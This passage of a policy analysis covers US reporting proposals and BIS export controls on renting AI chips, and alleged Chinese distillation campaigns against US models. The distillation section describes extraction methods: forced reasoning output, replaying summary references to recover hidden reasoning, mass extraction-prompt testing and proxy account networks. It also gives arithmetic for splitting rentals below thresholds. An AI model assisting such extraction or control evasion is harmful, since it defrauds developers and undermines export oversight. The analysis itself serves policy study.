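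This reading is probably too broad. The order behind § 7.308 was about foreigners who transact with a cloud provider "to train" a model, and the proposal's stated purpose concerns the use of rented infrastructure. The reading would also leave out a model developer that rents no computers to customers, so the duty would depend on a seller's other lines of business rather than on what it sold.

However, the department also considered arrangements other than ordinary rentals. Its examples include an investor that pays for shares in a foreign company partly with computing credits, and a US company that does the training itself for a foreign client, who may never use the chips directly. A rule could treat bulk generation for a foreign client in a similar way, but its drafters would have to add that provision.

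### The report for US developers

Section 7.308 leaves out American companies training models for themselves. In September 2024, the department proposed a separate rule for them, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (Federal Register, 2024). It would cover US developers and anyone in the United States who owns or acquires a sufficiently powerful computing cluster.

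| | Foreign training, January 2024 proposal | US training and clusters, September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The cloud provider, including on behalf of its foreign resellers | The developer or the cluster's owner |
| Trigger | A transaction that could lead to training a covered model | A training run above 10²⁶ calculations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ calculations a second with network links faster than 300 gigabits a second |
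| When | Within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
| Time to answer questions | 15 days | 30 days at first, then 7 days for clarifications |
| Results of safety tests | Not listed | Covered by the follow-up questions |
| Main statute | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Defense Production Act |

The September proposal would give the government earlier warning. A company filing on April 15 would have to include qualifying activities planned up to October 15. The bureau would then ask about the model's training, ownership and protection, and any tests for dangerous abilities. After reporting an activity, a company would have to confirm that it had nothing new to report for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

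The cluster threshold is high, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips. At 34 percent of their top speed, these would complete 10²⁶ calculations in about 34 days. A company with a smaller cluster could train a reportable model by taking longer, and then only the training threshold would apply. The bureau had also raised the network speed threshold from the 100 gigabits a second in Executive Order 14110. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

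The September proposal expressly counts fine-tuning as training. Its threshold applies to a training run, whereas the January trigger depends on the model, so the billion-token distillation step would fall far below the September threshold. Generating the tokens would not count as training, but a company with a large enough cluster would have to report it even if the cluster only ran inference.

### After the revocation of Executive Order 14110

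President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* linked the decision to competition with China and to fears in the technology industry that the order would hold back American AI. Two days after the revocation, the legal briefing *President Trump Revokes Biden Administrations AI EO What To Know* (2025) described the future of projects begun under the order as uncertain.

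Judging by the authorities cited in the two proposals, the January training report relied on the same emergency powers as the CIP, but only Executive Order 14110 had directed the department to use them to require such a report. Now that the order has been revoked, § 7.308 seems to have no legal basis without a new presidential order, although the CIP still has one.

The order behind the September proposal is also no longer in force, but the proposal probably still has some legal authority. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information about industries that support national defense, and an older order, Executive Order 13603 of 2012, passed that power to the department. The bureau used it in January 2024 to send AI developers a mandatory survey, before proposing a permanent rule. It could probably send another, though no order now tells it to do so or sets the thresholds.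 Neither proposal is known to have become a final rule.

### Researchers' proposals

Egan and Heim published their know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for computing providers in October 2023, the same month as Executive Order 14110. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim's threshold, set around the scale of GPT-4, would have applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. A provider would have had to cut off any customer who crossed the threshold without completing the checks.

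They opposed a complete ban on Chinese companies using US clouds, arguing that a provider can measure and switch off rented computing power, but nobody can recall an exported chip. Under their proposal, providers would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because their funding was unclear or they wanted far more computing power than the best current models needed. Section 7.308 is narrower because it covers only foreigners, but broader because it requires a report on every qualifying training run, even if the customer doesn't match a high-risk profile.

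Egan and Heim also considered customers who split their work between providers more carefully than the department did. They wanted providers to compare information but recognized that US antitrust law might restrict competitors from doing so. One solution was *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Heim and colleagues added that providers should measure how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total, because a company that trained a model in stages, moving from one provider to the next, might stay below the threshold for total use at each while still renting an unusually large cluster.

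After the January proposal, Heim and colleagues suggested going further by checking domestic developers and giving cloud providers legal authority to stop training or deployment that broke the rules. To limit the loss of privacy, providers would keep most measurements to themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

Some later proposals are stricter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes KYC in a system for pausing the development of advanced AI worldwide. Providers would log all use under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone without approval. This would make secret training on rented chips much harder, but it would need international agreement and would not cover the purchase of a model's output. Heim and colleagues came closer to covering this when they suggested that regulators might also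 set thresholds for deployed models, based partly on the scale of deployment. Such thresholds would reflect how widely a company runs its model, but would not identify the customers who take most of the output.

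## Export controls on renting advanced chips, 2025 to 2026

While its 2024 reporting proposals stalled, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was tightening its controls on who could buy advanced AI chips. These controls, which date from October 2022, had a large gap because a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy one of Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* points out.

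The gap came from what counts as an export under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a license to go abroad. Shipping a chip from California to Shanghai is an export, and so is letting somebody in Shanghai download controlled software. But according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that the EAR do not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The chip stays where it is and the customer receives only results. BIS also took the view that foreigners could remotely use software running on a US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

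Suppose an AI company in Shanghai wanted 5,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2024. It needed a license to import them, and BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. The company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license too, because since November 2023 BIS has required one for any buyer headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). However, a Malaysian data center company with no Chinese parent could buy the same 5,000 chips without a license and rent them all to the Shanghai company.

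### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to narrow the gap. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 15, 2025, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. The first was exempt, and BIS would presume approval for the second and denial for the third, which included China. One aim was to limit China's use of data centers in other countries.

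The rule also put a new export control on the unreleased weights of certain advanced models. This let BIS indirectly regulate some training on rented chips, because sending the finished weights to a customer abroad could be an export even though renting the chips was still not one.

Red flag 28 in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* concerned cloud providers that help train models with controlled weights. A red flag is a warning sign that a company should look into before going ahead with a deal. This one required less of providers than the reporting duty in § 7.308 of the 2024 proposal, and neither covered where the customer's training data came from.

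BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, but that month, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would replace the rule instead of enforcing it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure about the parts that had only restated older BIS guidance.

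### KYC as a condition for selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, BIS made it easier to ship some chips to China but added conditions on who could use them remotely. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the measure of computing power in US export rules, and memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are shipped.

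The company receiving the chips must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The license applicant must list any remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The applicant must also state that the facility will limit the infrastructure as a service (IaaS) it offers, for both training and inference, to keep out unauthorized customers.

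Unlike the 2024 proposed rule, these KYC conditions are law, though they bind only companies that want this kind of license. They may be hard to enforce because the company doing the checking is in China or Macau. BIS says it will routinely confirm that the relevant certifications are accurate, but it doesn't commit to a method. It expected about 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which can't include much work to identify the remote users.

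BIS's January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China and Macau. The Shanghai company therefore now had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia, even though US officials would presumably find the Malaysian one easier to inspect.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

By the spring of 2026, exporters were asking whether exports to those overseas subsidiaries still needed a license. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful class of chips from one section of the EAR to another, so a company could argue that the requirement lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. BIS rejected that argument in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. Anyone exporting these chips to a company with a D:5 or Macau parent needs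 a license for any destination outside the United States.

Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Beijing criticized the guidance but that lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction. As a concession to data centers, the guidance allowed "bona fide operators" who otherwise complied with the EAR to keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define "bona fide operator."

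The guidance covered who could receive chips, so the Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still rent them to a customer in Shanghai. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice.

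### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published. It is an interim final rule, so BIS put it in force before taking comments, which it will accept until January 19, 2027. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act allows this. The rule calls AI chips and models "Super Intelligence (SI)" chips and models because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents.

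Section 744.24, the new part of the EAR, still regulates the movement of chips rather than declaring that renting is an export, but it makes the license requirement depend on what the data center will do with them. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in D:5 or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of approval or denial.

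The rule also covers changes in use after the original sale. Otherwise, the Malaysian company could buy chips for local customers and switch to Chinese customers a month later. A data center that starts providing this kind of access after its chips arrive needs a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. BIS treats the change as a kind of transfer, although the chips may not move. This is probably the rule's largest departure from the 2009 opinion, which Wiley thinks BIS has narrowed considerably but not completely overturned.

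Companies also can't avoid the controls by putting the chips into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US parts, but companies can't use that exception when they know the chips are headed for a prohibited use.

#### The threshold and linked data centers

According to Morrison Foerster, a "significant" volume means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP at one data center or across several linked ones. Data centers are linked if they operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. An operator therefore can't split a Chinese customer's chips among linked data centers and count each one separately.

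It might be able to divide them among four unconnected sites. The law firms' descriptions of the rule also don't mention adding up what one customer rents from different operators. As with structuring cash transactions, a company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unrelated data centers and have more than 33 million TPP in total, while each data center stayed below the threshold.

It is also unclear whether BIS would count several Chinese customers at one site separately or together. BIS's introduction to the rule describes access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to access for companies in the plural. If BIS counts each customer separately, a data center could serve any number of medium-sized Chinese companies without a license. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the counting method key issues for public comment. It also suggests that operators consider separating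 the machines that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

#### Indirect access and ownership

The access can be direct or indirect. Indirect access presumably includes cases where a reseller in Singapore rents chips from the Malaysian company and lets a user in Shanghai run work on them. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 or Macau. This check is broader than the license test, which depends on the location of headquarters.

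This gives data center operators abroad a strong reason to learn who their customers are. The 2024 proposal would have required that only of US providers and their foreign resellers. But a US cloud company and a Malaysian one may differ greatly in their ability to trace a shareholder through several countries, and under the "knowledge" standard, what an operator could have found out again matters.

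#### Recommender systems

A Chinese customer can rent any number of chips for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products on shopping sites or choose the next video on social media. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption makes the license depend partly on what the chips are used for, and the same chips can run a recommender at one time and train a language model at another. Cloud providers would have to rely on what the customer tells them or on outside signs of how the chips are being used. A classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's, built to recognize language models, is of limited help in confirming that a customer is running a recommender. A customer could gain a lot from a false declaration, because it would remove the limit on chips altogether.

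#### Existing services

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those without a license by then must stop or "face future export restrictions", so a slow decision by BIS could force an operator to cut off a customer.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements significant but contestable. That seems right, since BIS had twice said supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR, and an operator could reasonably have relied on those statements.

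#### New license countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Nvidia would therefore need a license to supply the Malaysian company even if all its tenants were Malaysian. In those five countries, § 744.24 matters most for chips already there, while in Japan or Germany it is also the main check on renting out new ones. BIS threatens import restrictions and a worse status under the export rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

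The rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights. Red flag 28, the only warning sign about training written for cloud providers, presumably no longer applies to anything. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain chips that foreign factories make using US technology. Without that rule, BIS would have much less power over a chip made by a Taiwanese factory and installed by a Malaysian company.

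### From chips to tokens

TPP is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the bits keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip falls into BIS's most restricted class, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. (A chip with a TPP of 1,600 also qualifies if it packs enough performance into a small area.)

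The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 each. One exception in the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer outside D:5 and Macau receive more, up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, described even that amount as far below what it takes to train the most advanced models.

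The new threshold is strict if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training leading models from scratch. It would take 750 H200s about 12 years to complete 10²⁶ calculations at 34 percent of their top speed, the figure Heim and colleagues used.

It is a very loose limit on generating text. Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory, so it may use only a small share of its top speed. Suppose 750 H200s run a freely downloadable model with 100 billion parameters at 10 percent of that speed. Each chip then produces about 500 tokens a second, and together they produce about 32 billion tokens a day. At that rate, they would generate the tokens in the earlier distillation example, on the order of a billion, in about 45 minutes. One training pass over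 those tokens, at 34 percent of top speed, would take about 40 minutes more.

These speeds are assumptions, and the result changes a great deal with the size of the model and how well the operator runs it.

| Parameters used for each token | Tokens a day at 1% of top speed | Tokens a day at 10% of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 32 billion | 324 billion |
| 100 billion | 3.2 billion | 32 billion |
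| 1 trillion | 0.3 billion | 3.2 billion |

Even in the worst case in the table, a data center just below the threshold could generate a billion tokens in a little over three days. In the middle case at 10 percent, a single H200 could generate that many in about 23 days. If declarations were required above a billion tokens a month, as in the earlier illustration, the equivalent threshold for rented computing power would be about one chip. A threshold that low would cover nearly every start-up that rents hardware for AI.

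The table also shows a thousandfold range of output from the same number of chips, so an authority couldn't use TPP to work out how much text a customer had produced. TPP leaves out memory speed, which often matters more for generating text. An H100 and an H200 have about the same TPP, but the H200 can usually generate text faster because its memory is faster. BIS's January rule limited both TPP and memory speed, while the November threshold counts only TPP. The threshold also measures capacity at a given moment, so a company that rents 800 H200s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not.

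Computing power therefore seems a poor trigger for declaring output, and counting tokens is better where someone can count them. Capacity could still help check a declaration. If a model provider reported ten billion tokens a month from a data center that could produce a trillion, an inspector would have reason to ask how the remaining capacity was used. The inspector would need to know which models the provider ran, since otherwise the estimate of capacity could be off by a factor of hundreds.

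The threshold also doesn't measure what a company buys through an API, and the strongest US models aren't available to download and run on rented chips. Section 744.24 could still cover some API sales because it includes computing power provided "for" a Chinese company, but that is a question of legal interpretation.

### Reactions to the rule

BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls. If a Chinese company needs a license to receive a thousand chips, letting it use the same chips over the internet without one makes little sense. BIS is concerned with both training and running advanced models, and mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses.

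John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This is true of the newest chips, but BIS had opened the way to H200 sales to China ten months earlier. A Chinese company might now get a license to own H200s in Shanghai while the company it rents from in Malaysia is still waiting for a license to rent them out. The two policies are compatible if the government mainly wants to control each deal, but harder to reconcile if it wants to limit China's total computing power.

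China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting chip supply chains, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also argued that the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders. Its statement did not address whether Chinese companies had used rented chips to get around the earlier controls.

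Some of the criticism in the United States concerns how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS staff have the most experience with the EAR, and a round of public comment would probably have caught several of the uncertainties above. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the department as rushing and noted that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. The government had some reason to hurry. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies months to sign new rental contracts,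 and there were already reports that chips bought by Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, might have reached China.

The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so there is no evidence yet on how many licenses BIS will grant or how many data centers will drop their Chinese customers. If the rule makes rented chips scarce, Chinese developers will have more reason to get as much as they can out of each training run. Buying a stronger model's worked solutions, which requires an account rather than a data center, is one of the cheapest ways to do that.

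## The distillation campaigns against US models

US companies say Chinese AI developers were buying answers from their models well before the November rule made chips harder to rent. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published how many exchanges (a request and the model's answer) it attributes to each company.

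### The February 2026 disclosure

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are the 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier.

MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at using software tools and at *agentic* coding, in which a model works through a long programming task by itself. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot wanted similar skills, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

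DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, but that share is a poor guide to what it gained, because some of what it asked for was unusually valuable. It prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives a student model examples of how to solve a problem as well as the solution. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

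The account details were false, so Anthropic linked the accounts in other ways. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic used metadata (information attached to a request, apart from its text) to trace activity to particular DeepSeek researchers and, in Moonshot's case, to match it to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. It also used IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check the matches.

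### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In June, Anthropic sent a letter about Alibaba to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Lawfare reported that Anthropic accused Alibaba-affiliated operators of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 80 percent more than the February total for all three laboratories.

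Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five. The daily rates below are simple averages, assuming that "between May and July" means all three months.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
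| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached its February total in about four hours. Some of this growth may reflect better detection, but Anthropic doesn't say how much. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the table, so the two can't be added.

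Alibaba's campaign was the closest to typical distillation. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then saved the results to train its Qwen models. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also used Claude to grade answers and write practice tasks.

In other cases, the requests came from ordinary users. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude. These requests were real work and would have looked that way to Anthropic, and an account holder asked to declare a purpose could truthfully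 have said "customer service" or "software development."

SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. Anthropic's records would show those people's requests but would not list SenseTime as a customer. MiniMax entered the proxy business itself through a shell company.

Anthropic had tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training by returning a summary of the reasoning, with a reference that Anthropic's systems could use to look up the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

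### Exchanges per account

The February average of about 670 exchanges per account is misleading. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so its average must have been at least 3,400. Anthropic also found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so the accounts may have made more requests than the distillation figures include. Anthropic didn't say how long the February campaigns lasted, so the 670 exchanges could have been made in a day or over a year.

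The later disclosures give enough detail to calculate daily averages.

| Campaign | Days | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 45 | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 10 | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
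| Xiaomi | 20 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customers | 10 | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

The Zhipu row assumes that all 770,609 exchanges went through the 273 accounts. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, so many more may have gone through those accounts.

The rates differ by a factor of about 150. A threshold of 500 exchanges a day would have caught Alibaba's campaign on its busiest day, but the other campaigns' average rates were below it. Moonshot's relay accounts, at six exchanges a day, look like occasional chatbot users. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a large share of Anthropic's genuine customers.

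### OpenAI, Google and the White House

Other US developers have published less. In a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were developing ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers," as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. News reports on the memo give no count of accounts or exchanges.

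Google described one attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's February total, which covered campaigns by three companies, was about 160 times as large. Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in written testimony that Elon Musk's xAI has made similar accusations.

In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy US models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's figures for the number of accounts are on the same scale.

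### The joint advisory of September 8

The US government's most detailed account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report includes all of these companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

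According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers that resell access, and aggregators that remove information about the user. They also used proxies known as transfer stations and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a provider blocked one route, their systems automatically switched to another.

The agencies recommend that US companies look for subscribers whose usage is out of proportion to what they pay, new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists more signs from the advisory, including groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions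 of queries on one topic. Most of these signs concern what an account does, and none requires knowing who really owns it.

The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would have no way to find out. The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't say who would organize this or what legal protection the participants would have.

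### How strong the evidence is

The advisory adds less independent evidence than readers might expect from the agencies that issued it. The agencies don't show the data behind most of their findings, and some details, such as MiniMax's 24-hour switch to a new Claude model, had already appeared in Anthropic's February post. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to withhold evidence, but readers can't tell which findings come from the agencies' own sources and which come from the companies.

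Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period given. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so distilling it doesn't require a fraudulent account.

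The agencies say the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness," a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. SecureWorld points out that the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction.

Anthropic's counts are better evidence because they come from its own logs and include time periods and numbers of accounts, but they are still one company's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and argued in February that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls. The number of exchanges seems the most reliable part of its account, while attributing them to a particular laboratory requires more judgment.

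The hardest part to establish should be whether the laboratories trained on the answers. Anthropic could see SenseTime's training in its conversations with Claude, because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three laboratories named in February had replied to the allegations when TechInformed published its report. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, according to The News, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web. Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound," as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse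 Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Neither statement, as reported, addresses particular accounts or numbers.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that US developers face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. The point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened.

### How much distillation mattered

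The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement." This is a much stronger claim than saying the campaigns took place, and the evidence for it is thin. EconoTimes observes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

Part of the agencies' argument is that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the data DeepSeek took from US models. But buying that data, which consisted of the models' answers, was probably cheap. At the $20 per million tokens assumed earlier, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000, and DeepSeek would have had to buy 280 billion to double its stated cost. The agencies have a better case if "true cost" means what US companies spent developing the models that produced the answers.

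The volume of data doesn't settle the question either. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, they would total about 150 billion, or 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Most of what a large model learns must therefore come from other data. But developers use worked reasoning late in training, when a small amount can have a large effect.

许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 71.8 percent when trained on summaries of that reasoning. This is good evidence that full reasoning is more valuable to steal than summaries. It doesn't show how much either kind of training helped, because the report gives no score for the same model before distillation.

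Outside observers mostly take a middle position on how much distillation helps. The Interconnects newsletter's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged." A laboratory with no training process for some skill can improve enormously with a little data from the leading model. Much of the rest is routine processing and refining of data the laboratory already has, which several companies' models could do. Just Security cites a Brookings Institution view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to US models with far less computing power.

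*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, compares the best US and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the period when the gap narrowed came before the earliest campaigns in the advisory, and the gap widened in a year when the agencies say the campaigns were well under way. This timing counts against distillation as the main cause of Chinese progress, but it doesn't rule out a large effect, because the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP also warns that the scores can't distinguish Chinese engineering from copied capabilities.

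Distillation probably saved these companies a good deal of time on particular skills, especially reasoning and agentic coding, but they could probably have built fairly strong models without it. They could test this by training the same model with and without the answers they bought, but they have no reason to publish the result.

### Identity and ownership checks

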